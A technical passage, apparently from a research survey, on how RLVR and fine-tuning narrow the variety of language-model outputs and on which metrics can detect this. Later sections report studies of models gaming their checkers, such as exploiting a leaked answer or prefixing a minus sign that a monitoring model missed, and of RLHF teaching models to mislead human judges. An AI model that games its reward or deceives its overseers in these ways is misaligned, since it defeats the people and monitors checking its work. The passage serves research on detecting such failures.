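Testing whether RLVR narrows the range of correct answers in practice requires a way to tell when two correct answers are really different. d'Aliberti and colleagues built the ModeBench benchmark for this. Its checker returns either "failed" or the solution mode that the response reached. In Countdown, one of its five domains, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6 and 9 and a target of 18, the expressions 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 × 6 ÷ 3 belong to different modes, but 6 × 9 ÷ 3 belongs to the same mode as 9 × 6 ÷ 3 because only the order of multiplication differs. The other domains are graph colouring, short Python functions, algebra by a sequence of legal moves, and choosing ingredients that meet nutritional limits. During training, every correct response receives the same reward, regardless of its mode.

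The obvious measure of variety is the number of different correct answers in, say, eight samples. But this number can rise just because the model is right more often. Let p be the probability of a correct response and $w_c$ the share of correct responses that belong to mode c. The expected number of different correct modes in K samples is

$$\sum_c \bigl[\,1 - (1 - p\,w_c)^K\,\bigr],$$

which grows with p. The measure that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose, pairwise correct-mode diversity, depends only on the shares:

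$$\mathrm{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c w_c^2.$$

PCMD is the chance that two correct responses to the same prompt belong to different modes. It is 0 when every correct response uses the same mode and 1 − 1/m when correct responses are spread evenly over m modes. If we count only correct responses, the effective number of modes defined in the opening section is 1/(1 − PCMD).

Suppose a policy is right 10% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly between two modes. Eight samples contain 0.67 different correct modes on average, and PCMD is 0.5. After training, the policy is right 90% of the time, but 95% of its correct answers use one mode. Eight samples now contain 1.31 different correct modes on average, nearly twice as many, although PCMD has dropped to 0.095. If training had instead multiplied the probability of each correct mode by nine, PCMD would have stayed at 0.5, because each mode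 would still account for half of the correct answers.

Researchers can estimate PCMD as the fraction of pairs of correct responses that mix modes. If six of eight responses are correct, five in one mode and one in another, then 5 of the 15 pairs of correct responses mix modes, and the estimate is 1/3. A prompt with fewer than two correct responses has no such pairs and drops out of the average. Accuracy can therefore still affect the average, because a more accurate model has more prompts included in it, and the added prompts may allow more or less variety than the others.

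### What ModeBench found

In their main comparison, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, using three RLVR methods (GRPO, Dr.GRPO and MaxRL). For each combination of method and domain, they trained the model five times on 384 problems and tested it on 128 others. Average PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. The sharpest fall was in the Python domain, where the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after training with Dr.GRPO.

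In a separate check, the researchers kept the set of prompts fixed by comparing only those with at least two correct responses both before and after training. They sampled 64 new responses per prompt in the graph-colouring and ingredient domains, using three models of different sizes. Dr.GRPO lowered PCMD in all 30 training runs.

Smaller models lost more variety. At the start of training on the Python problems, eight samples from Qwen2.5-0.5B contained almost eight different strings. By the end of all five Dr.GRPO runs, the model gave the same response every time it saw a given prompt, and on average only about a third of the problems had a correct answer among eight samples. Learning had also nearly stopped, because Dr.GRPO updates the model only on groups that mix correct and incorrect responses, and just 1.5% of groups did. Sampling more randomly did not restore the variety. Across the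 other four domains, no tested temperature raised the small model's PCMD above 0.021.

The benchmark's problems are synthetic and similar to one another, and the models trained on each set of 384 problems eight times. Training on a broad mixture of tasks might reduce variety less. Still, the checker in these experiments was exact, so rewards for wrong answers cannot explain the loss of variety.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven larger hosted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Average PCMD ranged from 0.14 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.32 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, equivalent to between 1.17 and 1.47 modes. On the hardest graph-colouring problems in this test, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were correct, but 95.1% of pairs repeated the same colouring. An even spread over the valid colourings would have repeated one about 19% of the time. With 512 attempts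 at each of the hardest Python problems, the model found 1.34 modes on average out of roughly 355.

We can't tell from these results whether RLVR caused the concentration, because the researchers didn't measure the same models before reinforcement learning. Some of the concentration came from the prompts. When the researchers removed a hint about the order of steps from the harder algebra problems, GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly one more mode in every eight correct responses.

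### Is the objective or the path to blame?

With a pass-or-fail checker, the KL-regularised optimum raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so their relative shares, and therefore PCMD, should not change. Feedback between sampling and reinforcement, which makes an early lead grow, should lower PCMD. PCMD fell in nearly every ModeBench comparison, so the optimum alone cannot explain that result.

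An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though they present it as evidence for their own account. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, rewarded both equally, and tried several penalty strengths. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model preferred. The exact optimum would have kept the original odds between the two numbers, so a run that settled on 2 must have done so because of chance in its training.

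In theory, the penalty strength λ affects how much probability wrong answers keep at the optimum, but not how the correct answers divide the rest. Yet when d'Aliberti and colleagues added a KL penalty to Dr.GRPO and varied λ from 0.001 to 0.3, stronger penalties preserved more variety among correct answers, so the weakly penalised runs had evidently not reached their optimum. With the strongest penalty, PCMD in the ingredient domain was 0.93, close to the untrained model's 0.91, as the formula for the optimum predicts.

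That much anchoring can limit accuracy. At λ = 0.3, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/0.3), or about 28, so a model that is right 1% of the time could reach only about 22%. In the algebra domain, the model trained with the strongest penalty produced a correct answer within eight samples on only 21% of problems.

The two explanations are compatible. The optimum matters most when rewards differ, as they usually do with a learned reward model, because even tiny differences in score decide which answer dominates. The path matters most when rewards are equal and the penalty is weak or absent, because little pulls the policy back towards its original distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues gave the rarer of two correct numbers a small bonus that made the two equally likely at the optimum, and in many runs the model kept producing both. This fits their account, but a bonus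 for rare answers also counteracts an early lead, so the result does not separate the explanations. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested a method that acts more directly on the path by replaying a stored example of each mode.

Other researchers still blame the direction of the KL divergence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that RLVR often improves single-attempt accuracy while lowering the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, and they think the field has neglected alternatives to reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, presented at ICML 2026, attributes the narrowing to reverse KL because reverse KL "reinforces the first high-reward trajectory found". If this is a claim about the optimum, it is hard to reconcile with GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis, which shows that the optimal distribution under reverse KL can have several peaks. As a claim about how the model changes during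 training, it is close to the explanation based on early leads.

### Variety lost before reinforcement learning

Both explanations take the reference model as given, but in most modern systems that model has already been through other training. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety each training stage removed from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, which has three lineages that share the same base model.

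The Think lineage went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, then DPO and then RLVR. Its roughly 2.3 million fine-tuning examples were step-by-step solutions written by only two other models. The Instruct lineage went through the same stages, but its examples came from a wider range of sources and contained no reasoning traces. The RL-Zero lineage applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

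For each of 15 tasks, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
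| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss in Think occurred before any reinforcement learning, while the model was only imitating examples. This is plausible because a model that learns to copy two similar writers will write like them. The final RLVR stage, which had no KL penalty, restored a little variety. These are averages, though, and on GSM8K reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base model's level.

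Think and Instruct used the same methods in the same order, so the methods alone cannot explain why they lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues point to the data, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. Supervised fine-tuning for Instruct started from the Think model that had already lost variety, so the −38 in the table is the net result of a large loss and a partial recovery. Broader data may have caused the recovery, or any further training on different material might have done the same. DPO's larger effect on Instruct is also ambiguous, because Think had little variety left to lose. Both lineages ended with about the same amount of variety, which suggests that the data influenced when variety was lost more than how much remained.

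Think reasons step by step before it answers, and this format might have pushed it towards the same answer each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the model skip its reasoning. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems, but diversity barely changed on most tasks. The narrowing was therefore in the model's weights and not a side effect of the reasoning format.

RL-Zero's 93% does not necessarily contradict ModeBench, where reinforcement learning alone removed much of the variety, because the two studies measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues' figure counts varied wrong answers as diversity, while PCMD does not. The RL-Zero models still got between 39% and 50% of GSM8K problems wrong, compared with 7% for Think. Errors are not the only source of their diversity, however. On algebra problems, the RL-Zero model trained on maths had about the same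 accuracy as Think with its reasoning turned off (49%), but its correct answers were twice as diverse. A majority vote over 16 samples improved its accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for Think without reasoning.

When correct answers earn equal rewards, the optimum of reinforcement learning preserves their relative probabilities under the reference model. If supervised fine-tuning has already made one correct answer nine times as likely as another, that ratio will remain even with a perfect reward and a perfect optimiser.

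### The case of text-davinci-002

Misunderstandings about training stages have led researchers to blame the wrong method for lost variety. In 2022, a forum user called janus described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time to odd questions such as "Are bugs real?", often assigning each successive token a probability above 99%. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the replies soon turned into nonsense. The post's original title, "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", wrongly blamed RLHF.

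In a correction later added to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus describes discussing the supposed effect of RLHF with dozens of people for months without anyone pointing out that OpenAI had not trained the model that way. OpenAI had instead used supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later post by researchers at Conjecture, compared this model with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. When asked for a random number, the older model strongly favoured 97, but the newer one did not. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the trained ones. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF limits how much entropy a model can lose, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such limit. Their result is consistent with the large loss of variety that Karouzos and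 colleagues later found in supervised fine-tuning.

However, the comparison does not rule out RLHF as a cause of collapse. It covered few prompts and only one RLHF model, and the later post acknowledges that GPT-4's technical report describes an RLHF model with lower entropy than its base model. janus also continued to attribute other cases of collapse to RLHF, including the summarisation policy with the odd template. Next-token entropy can also miss repetition, because a model may have many possible words to choose from at every step and still end every story with a wedding party. One commenter on the later post doubted that it was the right measure, and had found text-davinci-003's poetry much more repetitive than its predecessor's.

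## What do diversity measures show, and what do they miss?

The disagreement over text-davinci-003 was partly about measurement. Researchers use "diversity" for several quantities that can move in opposite directions on the same outputs, so both sides could be right.

### Four families of measure

The simplest measures count distinct word sequences. "The shop opens at nine" and "Doors open at 9 a.m." contain eight two-word sequences, all different, so the share of distinct sequences is 1. For "The shop opens at nine" and "The shop closes at nine", the share is 6/8, or 0.75. The first pair therefore counts as more diverse, although its sentences mean the same thing. Longer texts also repeat more sequences by chance, so a common correction, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), divides the number of distinct sequences by the number that random draws would produce.

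Embedding measures use a second network to turn each response into a vector, so that responses with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Diversity is the average distance between pairs of vectors. Most rewording has little effect on this average, but the result depends on which responses the network maps to similar vectors. The Vendi score converts the similarities between pairs of vectors into an effective number of responses, which ranges from 1, when all K responses are identical, to K, when they are all unrelated.

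Entropy measures use token probabilities. They respond to wording as well as content, and random text has very high entropy. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) proposes a variant that deals with both problems. It gives a set of responses to a separate base model and measures how improbable the last response is, given the others. If the responses share a pattern, the base model can use it to predict the last one, and the measured improbability falls. Random text remains improbable, so the method multiplies the result by a coherence term, which is low when the individual responses are implausible.

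With GPT-2 as the scoring model, noise scored 0.04, a single repeated answer 0.10, and a mixture of three coherent kinds of answer 0.26. But with the stronger Qwen2.5-3B, the coherent mixture scored 0.19 and a scrambled mixture 0.29, when the coherent mixture should have scored higher. The score therefore depends on the scoring model as well as the responses. Khoriaty and colleagues also acknowledge that responses can be diverse by this measure and still all fail at the task.

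The fourth family sorts responses into classes defined by the task. PCMD does this for correct responses. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) did it for programs in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They ran the programs on the same inputs and treated two as equivalent if all their outputs matched. These classes come closest to what a developer means by a different answer, but someone has to define them, which is much harder for stories than for programs.

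The choice of which family of measures to use can reverse a result. On the creative-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model's stories were more similar, even though their wording was more varied. On a third measure, which uses a classifier to judge whether responses contradict or imply each other, contradictions still outweighed implications, which on its own could be taken to mean that plenty of diversity remained after training.

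### Why a score for each output cannot reveal collapse

Developers often monitor a model by scoring its outputs one at a time and averaging the scores. If f(y) is the score of response y, the average is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,f(y).$$

Suppose 1,000 different stories each score 0.9. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over all of them has an average score of 0.9, and so does a policy that always writes the same one. Averaging more scores or scoring more qualities won't distinguish the two policies if the stories are equally good on each quality. To detect that the second policy has collapsed, we have to compare outputs with each other. For example, the chance that two samples are the same story is 0.001 for the first policy and 1 for the second.

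*Evaluation Blindness* cites a case from deployed AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. The case comes from Pandey's *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), which lists "distribution collapse" among seven failures that standard metrics can miss. Anyone watching accuracy alone would have missed the narrowing, though flat accuracy does not establish that it did any harm.

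### Variety within and across prompts

Most diversity measures compare several responses to the same prompt, so they can't show whether a model gives similar responses to unrelated prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, found a clear example when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise news articles. They always labelled a larger model's summary as better than the original human-written one in the training comparisons.

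The trained model used the same template in about 10% of its summaries, whether the article was about food fads, a Greek island or football. These summaries opened with "The article discusses", went on to what the author argued or described, and finished with what the article recommended. The larger model used the template at a similar rate (10.5%), but it appeared in only about 0.2% of human summaries. An AI judge still preferred the trained model's summaries to the human ones 78.5% of the time. The judge compared two summaries of the same article, so it could not detect a template repeated across articles.

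Outputs for the same prompt also became less varied. Embedding diversity among summaries of a single article was 0.07 to 0.08, compared with 0.24 for a model trained with DPO on human preferences about Reddit posts. Low diversity may be harmless or even useful for news summaries, because a factual article has a limited number of good summaries. The shared template is harder to defend, since different articles need different treatment.

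Pooling outputs from many prompts can hide a lack of variety within each prompt. If a model gives one fixed answer to each of 500 different questions, its pooled answers will look diverse only because the questions differ. Researchers should therefore calculate variety within each prompt before averaging, and measure similarity across prompts separately.

### Surface variety and deeper patterns

A model's stories can differ in characters, settings and vocabulary but still follow the same plan. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examined stories' emotional arcs, meaning how the mood changes from beginning to end, and their opening types, such as dialogue or a description of a place. Both became less varied even when the researchers used training methods designed to preserve diversity.

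The study argues that earlier work judged these methods mainly by word counts and embeddings, which may miss this kind of repetition. Ten stories about a sailor, a baker, a robot and so on will have different embeddings even if every one starts with the weather and ends with a reconciliation. The researchers tentatively conclude that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward, such as slightly higher scores for one kind of ending. If they are right, the narrowing is itself a result of reward hacking, and a developer who checked only surface diversity would mistake it for pure proxy overfitting. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) likewise reports that post-training reduces thematic, emotional and stylistic variation in fiction.

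Asking models for variety may not help much. In an experiment in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), several models took turns writing a story. Each saw all the previous stories and was told to be as different as possible. Each model repeated itself less, but the stories remained much more similar to each other than to human ones.

### Diversity among good outputs

Even a sound measure of meaning can mislead if it counts varied failures as diversity. To avoid this, Shypula and colleagues wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each specified the format of the input but not what the program should do with it. They sampled 32 programs per task and counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Their basic measure is

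$$\frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{K},$$

where K is the total number of samples.

This share, like a count of different correct answers, can rise just because more outputs are good, even if the good ones repeat more often.

The results followed this pattern. The researchers compared Llama models before and after several kinds of training and reported differences as effect sizes (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation). The table shows the results for preference-tuned models, which include those trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. A positive number means the preference-tuned models were more diverse.

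| Comparison on programming tasks | Measure | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-tuned against base | Embedding distance, all programs | −2.29 |
| Preference-tuned against base | Different valid programs | +1.29 |
| Preference-tuned against supervised fine-tuned | Different valid programs | +0.77 |
| Preference-tuned against supervised fine-tuned | Variety among valid programs only | −1.31 |

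Preference-tuned models wrote more repetitive valid programs than supervised fine-tuned models did, but they wrote enough additional valid programs to offset this. On 100 story prompts, preference-tuned models again scored lower than base models on diversity alone (−4.58) but higher when the measure also counted quality (+1.53). The story result is less secure because an AI judge rated both quality and similarity.

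The bar for a valid program was also low, because the tasks had no stated goal and a program that ran could not be wrong. The pairwise version of the measure, as printed, counts a valid and an invalid program as different. A model that wrote the same valid program 16 times and failed 16 times would score 0.52 with only one distinct valid program.

Whether to call the tuned model "more diverse" depends on the developer's purpose. The tuned model is the better choice for getting as many usable programs as possible from 32 attempts. But a developer who wants to know whether training narrowed the range of good answers needs to compare only the valid programs, and among those the tuned model's are less diverse.

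### What PCMD misses in the opening example

Looking only at good outputs also has a drawback. The table shows three pairwise measures for the runs from the opening section. Each is the chance that two responses from the stated group have different answers.

| Policy | All responses | Accepted responses | Correct responses (PCMD) | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.83 | 2/3 | 0.3 |
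| Run 1 (no failure) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| Run 2 (proxy overfitting) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 2/3 | 0.3 |
| Run 3 (output collapse) | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Run 4 (both) | 0.61 | 0.52 | 2/3 | 0.3 |

PCMD detects the collapse in run 3, where a single answer came to dominate the correct responses. It misses the collapse in run 4, where the policy gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, because the few correct responses are still divided evenly among three answers, as they were before training. The measures for all responses and for accepted responses detect both collapses but do not distinguish between them. None of the three measures separates run 1 from run 2.

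Collapse onto a wrong answer also happens in practice. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues found that every model was less accurate on this test with a majority vote over 16 answers than with a single answer, because the models tended to converge on the misconception.

Another difficulty is that a developer must know which responses are correct to calculate PCMD. If the developer can identify them only with the flawed checker, the result will be the figure for all accepted responses, with accepted errors counted as correct. In run 2 this would be 0.81, which looks healthy but includes a good deal of variety among wrong answers.

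### How much variety should there be?

"Collapse" implies a baseline, and people often assume that language models are always less varied than they should be. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found exceptions by comparing models with human data. Their collision ratio is

$$R = \frac{\text{chance that two model responses match}}{\text{chance that two human responses match}}.$$

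A ratio of 2 means the model's effective number of answers is half that of people. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers are too varied, or over-dispersed. For longer outputs, the ratio uses average similarity, scored from 0 to 1, instead of exact matches.

They tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a given demographic group. Three models gave too narrow a range of answers on every survey, with median ratios from 1.61 to 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. They then compared the structure of programs written by the same models with that of accepted human solutions from CodeNet, a collection of programming problems. Median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Programs from both Gemma models varied too little, while those from both Qwen models varied too much.

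Mistakes in the model's programs may explain part of the over-dispersion on CodeNet. The human programs had all passed tests, but the model's programs only had to parse as Python. Wrong programs can differ in more ways than right ones, as Shypula and colleagues' results for base models suggest. The survey comparison avoids this problem because opinions have no correct answer, and there the models' answers mostly varied too little.

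Fine-tuning on human answers moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, the median was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey. Fewer examples could make the ratio worse, and Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 at one point. Olmo 3's Think lineage, whose fine-tuning examples came from only two models, lost much of its variety. The eventual improvement fits that result, because in both cases the model's variety moved towards that of its training data.

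A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers. If 70% of people answer yes and 70% of the model's answers are no, the chance that two answers match is 0.58 for both, so R is 1. Skobelev and colleagues prove only the converse, that a model whose distribution is close enough to the human one must have about the right amount of variety.

The right baseline therefore depends on the claim. To show that optimisation caused a collapse, researchers should compare the policy with the reference model on the same prompts. To show that a model is too narrow for some use, they need a target from outside the model, such as survey responses or a list of the valid solutions. The two comparisons can give different results. If training raised R from 0.74 to 1, the effective number of answers would fall by about a quarter, but the model would end with the right amount of variety. Human targets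 also need care because they usually pool many people. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, model stories came closer to individual human stories but lacked the variety found across them. One human author writing repeatedly might lack that variety too.

### What to report, and at which settings

For a task with checkable answers, a diagnosis should include correctness and the chance that two responses differ, measured among all responses and again among the correct ones. If variety falls among all responses but not among the correct ones, and correctness rises, the model is probably just making fewer errors. If variety among all responses falls sharply while correctness stays flat, as in run 4, the model may have settled on a wrong answer. For open-ended writing such as stories, embedding distance is a reasonable start, but it needs a check for structures that recur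 within or across prompts. Word counts are useful mainly because a gap between them and the other measures reveals rewording.

Diversity scores mean little without the sampling settings. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Suppose two responses differ only in one token, which has two options, and the model favours one by 9 to 1. The chance that two samples differ is 0.18 at T = 1. At T = 0.6 the odds become about 39 to 1 and the chance drops to 0.05, although the model has not changed. Many developers also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold. At T = 0.6, a threshold of 0.95 applied after the temperature would exclude the rarer option entirely.

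Karouzos and colleagues used T = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.95 for every Olmo 3 model, but T = 1 in their summarisation study. These fixed settings made the Olmo 3 stages comparable, but may have made some moderate narrowing look almost total. It is safer to measure the policy at T = 1 without a threshold, and then again at the settings users will have.

The number of samples matters just as much for any measure that counts different answers. If a policy has ten equally likely answers, 4 samples contain 3.4 different ones on average, or 86% of the samples. With 32 samples, the average is 9.7, or only 30%. Shypula and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared valid programs, because a model that produced more valid programs would appear more repetitive. The chance that two samples differ is 0.9 at either sample size, and extra samples only make the estimate more precise. Pairwise measures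 are therefore better when the number of usable responses varies.

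## Can outputs, scores or the model's internals settle the matter alone?

Samples from a policy are enough to detect output collapse, as long as someone has decided which responses count as the same answer. In the opening example, two responses match with a probability of 0.15 after run 1 and 0.39 after run 3. Estimates made by counting matching pairs among 100 responses from each policy are typically off by about 0.01 for run 1 and 0.05 for run 3, which is easily accurate enough to tell the two policies apart.

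Runs 1 and 2 look the same in the samples because proxy overfitting depends on which answers are correct, and the samples do not show that. Call the six accepted answers A to F, and suppose that A, B and C have risen to a probability of 0.2 each while D, E and F have stayed at 0.1. This is run 1 if A, B and C are correct, and run 2 if D, E and F are. More samples would give more precise estimates of the probabilities but would not show which run it is.

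### Three impossibility results

Moya and colleagues extend this argument to everything a developer could log during RLVR. They assume that the checker stays fixed, accepts every correct response, and is the only source of information about correctness. Any set of labels that marks all rejected responses as wrong is then compatible with the checker. With six accepted responses, there are 2⁶ = 64 such sets.

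The training record in their analysis contains the prompts, the sampled responses and the checker's verdicts. It also contains the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and anything that a developer could calculate from them. The researchers defined the record this broadly so that their results would hold even with better logging.

The proof compares two worlds with the same starting policy, checker and random choices. In one world, A, B and C are correct, and in the other, D, E and F are correct. At the first step, both training runs draw the same prompt and sample the same response. The checker returns the same verdict, so both runs make the same update and start the next step from the same policy. Training never uses the true labels, so the same holds at every later step, and the two records remain identical however long training lasts.

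This leads to three results:

- **Detection.** Compare a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong. A monitor that uses only the record raises an alarm equally often in both. If it catches accepted errors 80% of the time, it also gives a false alarm 80% of the time when there are none.
- **Identification.** Suppose the developer already knows that some accepted answers are wrong and some are right. Reversing the label of every accepted answer produces another compatible world with the same record. The monitor's guess about answer A is the same in both worlds but correct in only one, so its two error rates add up to 1. In at least one of the worlds, it does no better than a coin toss.
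- **Selective control.** A developer would like to make accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely. A controller that uses only the record makes the same update in both worlds. If the update lowers the total probability of D, E and F and preserves that of A, B and C, it succeeds in the world where A, B and C are correct and does the reverse in the other. No update can succeed in both.

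The control result concerns the probability of accepted errors, not the hacked share, because the share can fall while accepted errors become more common. If the probability of a correct response rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and that of an accepted error rises from 0.3 to 0.35, the hacked share drops from 50% to 41%, but users see more accepted errors.

These worst-case results rule out a method guaranteed to work for every compatible set of labels, but a monitor may still succeed on a particular task. Many of the 64 sets would look obviously wrong to anyone who read the answers. If D is a program that just prints the outputs the tests expect, a programmer can discard the 32 sets that mark it as correct. Knowing that exactly three of the six answers are correct leaves only 20 sets, but it helps less, because reversing the labels in any of them gives another of the 20.

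Knowledge of the task, a reader who can judge the answers, or new inputs with known correct outputs can therefore settle the question. Relaxing the assumption that the checker accepts every correct response does not help, because it adds possible sets of labels without removing any. The results do not cover changes to the checker, and a new test may well supply the missing information.

Nobody can recover labels from data that do not depend on them. This is easy to forget when a detector has high reported accuracy, especially if it has access to the model's weights. If a detector reliably finds accepted errors, information about correctness must have entered through its training data, its assumptions or the people who use it. We can judge how far to trust the detector by finding out where that information came from.

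### Reward curves, KL divergence and entropy

During training, developers watch several numbers that require no labels. The table gives three of them for the opening example, along with correctness, which they are supposed to help developers infer. Entropy and KL divergence are in nats.

| Policy | Acceptance | KL divergence | Entropy | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.3 |
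| Run 1 (no failure) | 0.9 | 0.28 | 2.03 | 0.6 |
| Run 2 (proxy overfitting) | 0.9 | 0.28 | 2.03 | 0.3 |
| Run 3 (output collapse) | 0.9 | 0.94 | 1.37 | 0.6 |
| Run 4 (both) | 0.9 | 0.94 | 1.37 | 0.3 |

KL divergence and entropy separate the collapsed runs from the others, but none of the three numbers separates run 1 from run 2, or run 3 from run 4.

Training that works as designed produces a rising reward curve. In the idealised training that Moya and colleagues study, acceptance can never fall, whatever happens to the hacked share. They evaluated the same simulated run under two sets of labels. Correctness matched the reward curve exactly when they counted every accepted response as correct, but followed a different curve when they counted some accepted responses as errors.

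KL divergence does limit how much harm a flawed checker can do. Let $p_H$ be the probability of accepted errors under the policy and $p_{H,\mathrm{ref}}$ their probability under the reference model. Then

$$|p_H - p_{H,\mathrm{ref}}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

At 0.28 nats, the probability of accepted errors can change by at most 0.37. It rose by 0.3 in run 2 and did not change in run 1. Both results are compatible with the bound, which limits the size of the change but not its direction. The bound may also be too loose to be useful when the penalty is weak. Moya and colleagues show that a policy trained from the reference model with penalty strength λ stays within (1 − p₀)/λ nats of it, where p₀ is the initial acceptance rate. If p₀ is 0.6 and λ is 0.1, this allows 4 nats. The bound on the change in accepted errors is then 1.41, which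 excludes nothing because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee quality either. Staying close to the reference model keeps accepted errors rare only if they were already rare in that model's outputs. If a run has improved on the reference model, as run 1 has, a stronger pull towards it would undo some of the improvement.

An experiment by Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, shows the same ambiguity in a real model. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems, one with the answer leaked in the prompt and one without, and the first copy learned to use the leak. KL divergence and reasoning length rose in much the same way for both copies, so neither measure showed which one was using the leak.

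Entropy is harder to interpret because it usually falls when training goes well. Suppose a question has one right answer, and a model gives it half the time and divides the rest of its probability evenly among 50 wrong answers. Its entropy is 2.65 nats. After training, the model is right 99% of the time, and its entropy is 0.10. If the answer key had been wrong and training had raised the probability of a wrong answer to 99%, the final entropy would also have been 0.10.

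*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, attributes the fall in entropy to a feedback loop in which training keeps reinforcing the responses that already succeed, so their early lead grows. *R^3* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues, in their 2025 work on entropy in reasoning models, found that entropy collapses early in training and performance then levels off too soon. Low entropy can therefore be a warning that a model has stopped learning, even with a perfect checker.

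*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes most of the fall in entropy to tokens in responses that scored above their group's average. *UloRL* (2025) narrows this down to tokens the model already predicted with high confidence in rewarded responses. Leaving these tokens out of the update made entropy rise during training instead of falling in all three models tested. Neither explanation depends on whether the response was actually correct, so a developer could change the entropy curve by changing which tokens the model trains on, without fixing any flaw in the checker.

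Entropy might still be correlated with proxy overfitting across runs. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites an argument that a KL penalty both preserves entropy and reduces overfitting to misleading rewards. If so, runs with a strong penalty would tend to have higher entropy and fewer errors accepted by the proxy than runs with a weak one. But both effects would come from keeping the policy close to the reference model. A developer would need correctness labels to check whether the correlation held on a new task.

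*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* also reports that models with lower entropy were more miscalibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well. Measuring calibration requires knowing which answers are right, so this finding does not provide a way to judge quality from entropy alone.

### When the reader is a proxy too

Reading the outputs is the most obvious way to check whether they are correct. It works only to the extent that readers can recognise errors, and optimisation can make them harder to spot.

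Suppose a reader approves every correct answer and half of the accepted errors. The reader would estimate the correctness of run 1 at 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 and that of run 2 at 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Both estimates are too high, but they rank the runs correctly. Now suppose training in run 2 made its accepted errors more convincing, so the reader approves three quarters of them. The estimate for run 2 rises to 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.75, the same as for run 1.

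Wen and colleagues found evidence of this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They asked people working under a time limit to judge computer programs and answers to questions about long passages. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but people approved more of their answers, including a larger share of the wrong ones. Readers with more time or better tools might have caught more of these errors. But reward models are often trained on comparisons made by people who judge quickly, and a final check by similar readers would miss many of the same errors.

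The same applies when the reader is another language model. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the checker accepted the correct answer or any negative number. The trained model reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of its result. A monitoring model with 72 billion parameters usually failed to detect this from the reasoning, because nothing in the reasoning looked wrong.

Some researchers have therefore looked for signals that do not require anyone to judge the text.

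### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

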